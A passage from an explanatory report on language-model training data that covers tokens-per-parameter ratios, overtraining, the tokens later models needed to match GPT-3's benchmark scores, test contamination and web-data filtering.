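Meta made this approach prominent with LLaMA in 2023. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) recounts that LLaMA's developers accepted a higher training cost to get the best performance within a given budget for running the model. The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose sharply over the next two generations.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
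|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 1 trillion | 143 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

These models are all dense, so their total and active parameter counts are the same. The largest LLaMA model was close to the Chinchilla ratio, and only the smaller ones had ratios well above it. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta kept the 70-billion-parameter size but used 7.5 times as many training tokens.

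Meta used its own scaling law to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes experiments with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. For the final budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the fitted law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 563 billion parameters on 11.3 trillion tokens. The 405-billion-parameter model was therefore roughly compute-optimal by Meta's estimate, even though its ratio was almost twice Chinchilla's.

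That recommendation extrapolates by a factor of 3,800 in compute and depends strongly on the fitted exponent. The constants in Meta's paper, which are rounded to two digits, give about 10.5 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion. The exact split between parameters and tokens matters less than this difference suggests, because Meta found that loss changed little around the optimum at high compute. Its engineers could therefore settle on 405 billion parameters.

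Meta deliberately trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models well past their compute-optimal points because, it said, they "perform better than compute-optimal models at the same inference budget." By the 6ND estimate, training the 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. But Chinchilla has nearly nine times as many parameters, so it takes nearly nine times as much compute per token to run.

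Training a small model for this long also takes few resources compared with the rest of the project. The 8-billion-parameter run used about 2% as much compute as the 405-billion-parameter run, and Meta had already collected and filtered trillions of tokens for the larger model.

### How fast has the ratio risen?

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection that, across developers, training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models with downloadable weights. Recent models were trained on roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

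DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 20 times as many tokens per active parameter as DeepMind used for Chinchilla. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, 10.6 times as many as DeepMind. The rest of the increase, a factor of almost two, comes from DeepSeek-V3 having 37 billion active parameters instead of 70 billion.

Epoch AI's dataset on this question lists 37 models from March 2022 to July 2025 and gives the ratio of training tokens to parameters for 33 of them. An exponential trend fitted to those 33 ratios grows about threefold a year, close to the published figure. But two models from the summer of 2022, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, raise that estimate considerably because they had only two or three tokens per parameter. Without them, growth is about 2.4-fold a year. The developers of those two models had used ratios like GPT-3's, so part of the measured trend reflects the move from OpenAI's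 scaling law to DeepMind's correction of it.

The trend also depends on which model sizes are included. Llama 2 appears at both 29 and 286 tokens per parameter, because Meta trained the 70- and 7-billion-parameter versions on the same number of tokens. The dataset leaves out Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 and Qwen3, which would raise the most recent ratios. Some entries are guesses. Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok-1 as speculative, and it lists 29 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 2, though *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists that model's token count as undisclosed. The upward trend is clear in every version, but the increase could easily be anywhere from twofold to threefold a year.

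### Total or active parameters?

Tokens per active parameter and tokens per total parameter differ even more for Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, than for DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters, 1 trillion total parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. This is 484 tokens per active parameter and 15.5 per total parameter, compared with 400 and 22 for DeepSeek-V3. Both models are far above the Chinchilla ratio when only active parameters are counted, but close to it when all parameters are.

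The active parameter count is the right one for the serving-cost argument, because it determines most of the compute per token. But a mixture-of-experts model can store information in all of its parameters, so the total count is also relevant to how much text the model needs to make good use of its capacity.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two open models: a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion total parameters, of which fewer than 5 billion are active. Both were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, so the comparison is fairly direct. The mixture-of-experts model came within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark, with one-seventh of the active parameters. If only active parameters mattered, it should have performed much more like a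 dense model of about 5 billion parameters.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mixture-of-experts model also had two changes to its attention mechanism, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens. Even so, it suggests that total parameters are a better indicator of capacity than active parameters.

Results from DeepSeek's next generation of models also suggest that size affects knowledge more than reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained on similar amounts of data. Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion. Flash did worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, but it matched Pro on reasoning when it could generate more tokens before answering.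 Because Flash has fewer total and active parameters, the comparison can't separate the effects of total and active size.

Counting total parameters also makes the trend slower. In Epoch AI's data, tokens per total parameter grew about 2.3-fold a year, while tokens per active parameter grew threefold. Switching from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size raises tokens per active parameter even if the number of training tokens stays the same.

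Neither count directly measures how much data a model needs. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models and may not be best for a mixture-of-experts model under either count. A model may also have a high ratio because tokens were abundant or its design was inefficient. *EMO* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, consistently outperformed OLMoE, an earlier open model trained on five trillion tokens of the same data. The models' designs also differed, but the result shows that five trillion tokens were not necessary to reach OLMoE's level of performance.

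### Token counts of recent models

Developers kept using more tokens after Epoch AI's dataset ended. The table lists figures from Epoch AI, Tramel, *DeepSeek-V4* and *K2-Horizon* in order of tokens per total parameter.

| Model (developer, year) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
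| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI, 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (MBZUAI, 2026) | 379 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, 2025) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 55 | 1,294 |
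| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,636 |
| OLMo 3 32B (Allen AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 367 | 2,353 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, 2025) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 | 519 |
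| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, 2025) | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 833 | 7,143 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba, 2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Counting total parameters, most of the largest models were trained on 15 to 55 tokens per parameter. Small models have the highest ratios, and developers often train them on the same data as their large ones. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for every Qwen3 model, which gave the smallest a ratio of 60,000. Training it still took only about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's training compute. Google gave its smaller Gemma 3 models fewer tokens, from 12 trillion for the 12-billion-parameter version down to 2 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter version. The ratio still rose from 519 for the largest Gemma 3 model to 2,000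 for the smallest.

The token counts in different rows also aren't directly comparable, because tokenizers and types of text differ. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens by its own tokenizer, but estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers it compared against. About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for K2-Horizon were synthetic rather than human-written.

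Total parameter counts have started to grow quickly again. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to arxiviq's summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*. Training it at Kimi K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter would have taken about 50 trillion tokens.

Outsiders can only guess at the size of closed models. Erdil estimated in December 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion total parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He inferred this from how fast the companies generated tokens and how much they charged. OpenAI sold GPT-4o's output for $10 per million tokens at 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo's cost $30 per million and reached at most about 55 tokens a second. Erdil said his estimate for GPT-4o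 could easily be off by a factor of two.

Estimating a ratio from such figures would magnify any error in model size. Since C ≈ 6ND, tokens per parameter (D/N) is about C/(6N²), so a twofold error in N becomes a fourfold error in the ratio, even if the training compute C is known exactly. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, which is harder to infer than the total when the design is unknown. Developers of closed models face the same serving costs and probably overtrain too, but their ratios are unknown.

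### The costs of overtraining

Each additional token helps less than the one before. With the corrected constants, raising the training tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model from 160 billion (the Chinchilla ratio of 20 per parameter) to 1.6 trillion lowers its predicted loss by 0.095. The next tenfold increase, to 16 trillion, lowers it by 0.041, and the one after that by 0.018. The model's limited size adds 0.173 to the predicted loss however many tokens it trains on.

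Sardana and colleagues tested how far the improvement continues. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and no repeated data. Loss kept falling and average benchmark scores kept rising, with no plateau. However, only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The next smallest stopped at 1,000, and the 2.5-billion-parameter model at 500.

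Harm de Vries had argued that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's loss. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of such a limit in these experiments. DeepMind's formula does imply one, but with the corrected constants it is at about 15% of the compute-optimal size.

When Sardana and colleagues fitted a scaling-law formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of further tokens. Adding longer runs flattened the fitted curves, but no version of the formula matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Heavily used models should therefore probably be somewhat larger, with fewer tokens per parameter, than the serving-cost calculation suggests.

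Overtraining might also make a model harder to adapt. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model, for example on sample conversations so that it follows instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more training tokens. After fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a science exam. On general tests, it only matched a version trained on 1.5 trillion.

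The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, so it is unclear whether larger models avoid the decline or would reach it with more training.

Springer and colleagues propose that longer training makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Past a certain number of tokens, this extra damage outweighed the benefit of further training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

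Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace much of the problem to learning rates. They argue that lowering the learning rate during the main training run, as is usual, leaves the model in a "sharper" region, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss quickly, and that fine-tuning then erases more of what the model had learned. They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, the models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities.

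On this account, developers could reduce the damage by changing the learning rate in either stage, without training on fewer tokens. Springer and colleagues agree that gentler fine-tuning helps, but they warn that it can also keep the model from fully learning the new task. The final learning rate alone doesn't easily explain the fragility of their small models, because it fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained for longer were more fragile. However, the longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates, which may have made those models sharper.

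Developers have gone well past 2,500 tokens per parameter anyway. K2-Horizon's dense models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters were trained on roughly 5,900 and 3,100 tokens per parameter, and the larger one beat open models of similar size on most benchmarks after fine-tuning. Its developers kept the learning rate mostly constant through the main run, averaging the last saved versions instead of lowering the rate until the next stage. They also reported that long fine-tuning made their small models prone to repeating themselves, which took an extra round of training to correct. The extra tokens may still have harmed the models, because nobody has compared them with versions trained on fewer tokens before the same fine-tuning, though the K2-Horizon team has released the saved versions needed to do so.

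## How many tokens did successive models use to match GPT-3?

Most later models that matched GPT-3 used more training tokens, because developers made them much smaller. In 2025, researchers at Meta beat GPT-3's score on MMLU with a model less than 1/180 of its size. They trained it on 14 times as many tokens as GPT-3, using about a thirteenth of the compute. However, MMLU scores exaggerate the improvement, partly because developers train newer models on more multiple-choice questions.

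### GPT-3's scores and the models that reached them

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU and tested GPT-3 on it. They gave the model five sample questions with answers, then a test question with four options, and counted as its answer the letter from A to D with the highest probability. GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 34.5% for non-specialists recruited online and 25% expected from guessing.

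A second comparison uses HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a story or a set of instructions. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, GPT-3 scored 78.9% on it without being shown sample questions, while people score 95.6%.

The table combines results from several developers. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) compares Meta's first LLaMA models with most of the older models. The Llama 2 figures come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), and the scores of the three smallest 2025 models come from *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Training compute is the 6ND estimate, and dashes mark missing scores. LLaMA 7B and OLMo 2 1B scored below GPT-3 on MMLU but are included for comparison.

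| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9 | 78.9 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0 | 79.2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6 | 80.8 |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 44.8 | – |
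| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | 35.1 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3 | 77.2 |
| phi-1.5 | 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37.6 or 44 | – |
| phi-2 | 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 56.7 | – |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2025 | 1.5 billion | 4 trillion | 3.6 × 10²² | 42.4 | – |
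| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 52.4 | – |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 2025 | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 47.4 | – |

Microsoft's phi-1.5 has two MMLU scores. Microsoft reported 37.6%, while Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which used five sample questions, gave about 44%.

### Did the number of tokens fall?

GPT-3 and Gopher each used 300 billion training tokens, most of the 2023 models used 1 to 2 trillion, and the 2025 models used 4 trillion or more.

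The number of tokens needed to match GPT-3's MMLU score probably fell, but the table doesn't show by how much. Gopher used the same number of tokens as GPT-3 and scored 16 points higher, so it would presumably have passed GPT-3's 43.9% with fewer. Its larger size explains little of its lead, since the scaling law predicts that going from 175 to 280 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.009. Touvron and colleagues suggest that Gopher did well on MMLU because DeepMind trained it on far more books. On HellaSwag, it scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-3.

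Phi-1.5 used half as many tokens as GPT-3. That would be the fewest of any model that matched GPT-3, but Phi-1.5 counts as a match only by the leaderboard's score, not by Microsoft's. It is also a special case because a stronger model wrote most of its training text. Among the models that matched GPT-3 on HellaSwag, Megatron-Turing NLG used the fewest tokens, with a score that Hoffmann and colleagues list as 80.2%. It used 10% fewer tokens than GPT-3, but it has three times as many parameters and took 2.7 times the compute.

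Developers had little reason to look for the fewest tokens needed to match GPT-3. After 2022, training a very large model on few tokens would have wasted compute. So even if no model matched GPT-3 on, say, 50 billion human-written tokens, that doesn't show it was impossible.

Comparing models of similar size is the most informative, but there are few good pairs. GLM-130B is the closest match to GPT-3. It is a quarter smaller, used a third more tokens and about the same compute, and scored one point higher on MMLU. That suggests almost no progress in two years, although about half of GLM-130B's training text was Chinese.

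Later small models used both more training tokens and different methods. Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters did no better than guessing after training on 300 billion tokens. Meta's models of those sizes scored 35.1% and 46.9% after 1 trillion tokens, and Llama 2 7B scored 45.3% after 2 trillion. No one trained an older and a newer model of the same size to the same score.

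The scaling law can stand in for the missing older model. It predicts that a 13-billion-parameter model built with DeepMind's methods would need 1.4 to 5.7 trillion tokens to match GPT-3's loss, depending on the constants used. LLaMA 13B matched GPT-3 on both MMLU and HellaSwag after 1 trillion tokens. This suggests that the number of tokens needed at a fixed size fell, though possibly by as little as 30%.

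MobileLLM-R1 and OLMo 2 1B, which both have around 1 billion parameters, used almost the same number of training tokens. MobileLLM-R1 scored five points higher, although it is a third smaller. Zhao and colleagues emphasize the comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, which used more than eight times as many tokens as MobileLLM-R1. MobileLLM-R1 matches or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several mathematics and coding tests, but it has 59% more parameters and scores five points lower on MMLU.

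### Models that should have been too small

Under the scaling law, a model would need at least 1.4 to 6.0 billion parameters to match GPT-3's loss, depending on the constants. MobileLLM-R1, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are all smaller than 1.4 billion. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 494 million parameters and scored 47.5% on MMLU.

If these models really matched GPT-3's loss, the equal-loss curve must have shifted a long way. GPT-3's limited size and data together add 0.191 to its predicted loss. With the corrected constants, MobileLLM-R1's size alone would add 0.364, so making each token more useful could not close the gap alone. To match GPT-3's loss after training on 4.2 trillion tokens, MobileLLM-R1 would also need each parameter to be as effective as about 15 in DeepMind's models.

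But a model can match GPT-3's MMLU score without matching its loss. The formula predicts loss on DeepMind's broad mixture of text, whereas MMLU tests academic knowledge in one format. Developers can improve a small model's MMLU score by training it on more educational text, even if the model becomes no better at predicting novels or forum posts.

Common-sense tests suggest that this is part of what happened. Zhao and colleagues report scores on the same eight tests as the LLaMA paper, including HellaSwag. MobileLLM-R1 averages 58.6% and Qwen3-0.6B 55.3%. LLaMA 7B's scores average 66.1%, even though it scored at least 12 points lower than both on MMLU. The two papers may have scored the tests slightly differently, but the difference is probably too small to reverse the order.

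HellaSwag results for larger models are also consistent with a minimum size. Llama 2 7B was trained on twice as many tokens as LLaMA 7B. It scored 10.2 points higher on MMLU but only 1.1 points higher on HellaSwag, and its HellaSwag score of 77.2% was still below GPT-3's. The small models therefore show that what it takes to pass an academic exam has changed a lot, but not that a model with under a billion parameters can match GPT-3 at predicting text in general.

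### When did each model pass 44%?

A model's total training tokens are only an upper limit on the number it needed to match GPT-3, because it may have reached GPT-3's score of 44% before training ended. Chinchilla finished 24 points above that score, so it must have passed it well before its 1.4 trillionth token. Llama 2 7B finished only 1.4 points above it, so it probably passed it near the end of training.

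Scores from saved intermediate versions would show how many tokens each model had used when it matched GPT-3, but developers seldom publish them for MMLU. Touvron and colleagues plotted LLaMA's scores throughout training on HellaSwag and several other tests, but not on MMLU. Most of the plotted scores rose steadily as loss fell. Their paper also lists MMLU scores for two versions of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which scored 55.1% after its original run and 62.8% after further training. Both scores are well above GPT-3's.

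MobileLLM-R1's results suggest that a model can pass the threshold suddenly. Its training ended with a stage called mid-training, which used 200 billion tokens with more mathematics, code, and questions and answers. In a shorter experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model scored 27.9% on MMLU after about 1 trillion tokens of ordinary training, barely above guessing, and 36.3% after mid-training.

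The earlier tokens mattered too. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a tenth of the learning rate in the main stage, the model scored 27.5% before mid-training and 27.6% after it. The original model had almost the same score after 1 trillion tokens, but it was much better prepared to benefit from mid-training. MMLU scores can therefore fail to reflect learning that has already happened.

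Chance may also affect when a model passes the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that MMLU results fall into separate clusters, while the models' pretraining losses form a single smooth distribution. So two training runs with almost the same loss could land on different sides of 44%.

### Should the teacher's tokens count?

Some of the small models learned from stronger models that had been trained on many tokens. During mid-training, MobileLLM-R1 learned to predict the next token and also, through distillation, to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, assigned to every possible next token. Meta had trained the teacher on about 15 trillion tokens.

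Adding those to MobileLLM-R1's own 4.2 trillion gives about 19 trillion, or 64 times GPT-3's total. A developer who can already download the teacher needs only the 4.2 trillion. An estimate of how much text it takes to produce the capability from scratch should include the teacher's tokens, though counting all of them toward one student overstates that student's share, because the same teacher can train many others.

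The same problem arises when counting compute. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher over 200 billion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which adds 13% to the compute needed to train MobileLLM-R1. Training the teacher took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 times as much as training the student. In an older example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with only 3% of the training compute.

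Microsoft instead used a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to write textbook-like passages and exercises as training text for its phi models. Phi-1.5 made five passes over a dataset of about 30 billion distinct tokens. Phi-2 made between five and six passes over about 250 billion, which included filtered web pages. GPT-3 trained on a similar number of distinct tokens, about 240 billion, but phi-2 scored 13 points higher on MMLU with less than 2% of the parameters.

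These results show that a small model can learn a great deal from a small amount of carefully written text. The same amount of human writing, 30 billion tokens, might not teach it as much, because the phi models trained on text in which GPT-3.5 had condensed what it learned from a much larger collection. OpenAI hasn't published the size of that collection, so outsiders can't calculate the total number of tokens behind the phi models.

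### Leaked questions and exam practice

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, but they had collected the questions from freely available websites. Later models could have been trained on both those websites and the finished test.

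Rewriting the questions is one way to check for memorization. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), every model tested did worse on rewritten MMLU questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by 15.7%. Some of the drop may be because the new questions are harder. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux, two improved versions of MMLU, don't systematically check for overlap with training data.

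Developers can raise a model's benchmark scores without leaking any test questions by training it on similar ones. *Skill-Mix* (2023) calls this "cramming for the leaderboard" and points out that a strong model can easily generate the practice material. Zhao and colleagues describe their way of choosing data as benchmark-free, but almost 1% of the final 100 billion tokens came from the training questions of benchmarks other than MMLU, including two multiple-choice science exams.

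Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of such practice. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, using 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or about 30 million tokens. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. If the newer models had been ahead because they knew more, the same fine-tuning should not have erased their lead.

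Changing the question format gave the same result. MMLU normally lists the options and asks for a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers, without listing the options, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points. Newer models had no significant advantage on HellaSwag, which normally uses this second format, but they led by 11 points when the researchers turned it into a lettered multiple-choice test.

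Training on practice questions has an especially large effect near GPT-3's level, because many models of that period had only just begun to do better than guessing. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above 25%, the score expected from guessing, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 practice questions, their scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times less. That difference is larger than the entire thirteenfold fall in compute from GPT-3 to MobileLLM-R1.

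In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points more than GPT-3, with a sixteenth of the parameters, which showed the value of such fine-tuning. GPT-3 with similar fine-tuning would be a fairer baseline for today's small models, and it would probably score well above 43.9%.

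### Differences in scoring

Small leads over GPT-3 may also come from differences in testing. GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU without sample questions, six points lower than with five. The LLaMA paper lists PaLM 62B at 53.7% in one comparison and 55.1% in another. Meta reports 45.3% for Llama 2 7B, while *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) reports 46.1% for the same model.

Llama 2 7B's 1.4-point lead over GPT-3 is about as large as these discrepancies, so it is better to treat the two as tied. LLaMA 13B's three-point lead is slightly more likely to be real. The leads of Chinchilla and phi-2 are too large for scoring differences to explain.

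### Matching Llama 2 70B

Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU in 2023, far enough above guessing that the threshold effects around GPT-3's score matter less. Several models have come close to it:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3 |
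| LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 68.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 |
| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 67 |

PaLM, the largest model, used the fewest tokens, and the small models of 2024 used more than any of the older ones. At around 70 billion parameters, there is no sign that token use fell between 2022 and 2023. Llama 2 70B scored 1.3 points higher than Chinchilla, but Meta trained it on 43% more tokens than DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

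Instruction training affects scores at this level too. Touvron and colleagues used a brief round of it to raise LLaMA 65B's score from 63.4% to 68.9%, which matched Llama 2 70B without the additional 600 billion tokens that model was trained on. Phi-3-mini also had instruction training, and Microsoft again used synthetic text, so its elevenfold saving in compute compared with Llama 2 70B isn't a clean measure of progress.

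Llama 3 8B is better evidence of a real improvement. Meta trained it with about as much compute as Llama 2 70B, but used a smaller model and 7.5 times as many tokens. According to the scaling law, that should have made it clearly worse. Depending on the constants, a compute-optimal model would need only about a sixth to a half as much compute to reach Llama 3 8B's predicted loss as to reach Llama 2 70B's.

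Yet Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two models perform about equally well. More generally, after every model had received the same exam practice, newer overtrained models performed about as well as older, larger ones trained with the same compute. Something other than exam practice must have made up for the inefficiency of overtraining. Better data, better training methods and a scaling law that overstates this inefficiency could each explain part of the result.

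## How much did better training data reduce the tokens needed?

Better training data may be one reason Llama 3 8B did better than the scaling law predicts. In experiments where only the training text changes, models trained on the best filtered datasets need between a half and a ninth as many tokens to reach some exam scores. On common-sense tests, filtering saves few tokens or none. Filtering also discards most of the text developers collect, so it reduces the number of training tokens needed far more than the amount of raw text needed.

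### From web pages to training data

Most open datasets start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has grown since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, turned 96 snapshots of the archive into two datasets.

| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text, keep English pages, and remove adult sites and very repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
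| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Apply further rules, such as removing pages where few lines end in punctuation | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Keep pages that a classifier rates as educational | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

A web page's file contains menus and code as well as the main text. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but it includes many of the menus, so Hugging Face extracted the text again with a stricter program. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of stricter extraction. It introduced a competition in which researchers select data from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text and train identical models on their selections. One of the competition's measures, CORE, averages 22 tests on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored about 24 with stricter extraction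 and 20.7 with Common Crawl's text.

Removing more duplicates does not always produce better training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them were barely better than models trained on the text with duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords, possibly because good pages are more likely to stay online and reappear in later snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot kept five times as much text and produced better models.

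To build FineWeb-Edu, the team had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on school-level knowledge. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3.

Li and colleagues used an even simpler classifier, which scores a page by its words and word pairs. They trained it to distinguish random web pages from explanatory text, which came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, and from popular posts on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. After the earlier steps, they kept the top-scoring 10% of the remaining pages. Together, these steps reduced the 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, a dataset called DCLM-Baseline.

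OpenAI had also filtered GPT-3's web text with a classifier, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. When Li and colleagues used similar examples, their 7-billion-parameter models scored 37.5 on CORE, compared with 41.0 with the explanatory text. Developers were already filtering in 2020, so much of the improvement since then may come from better choices about what to keep.

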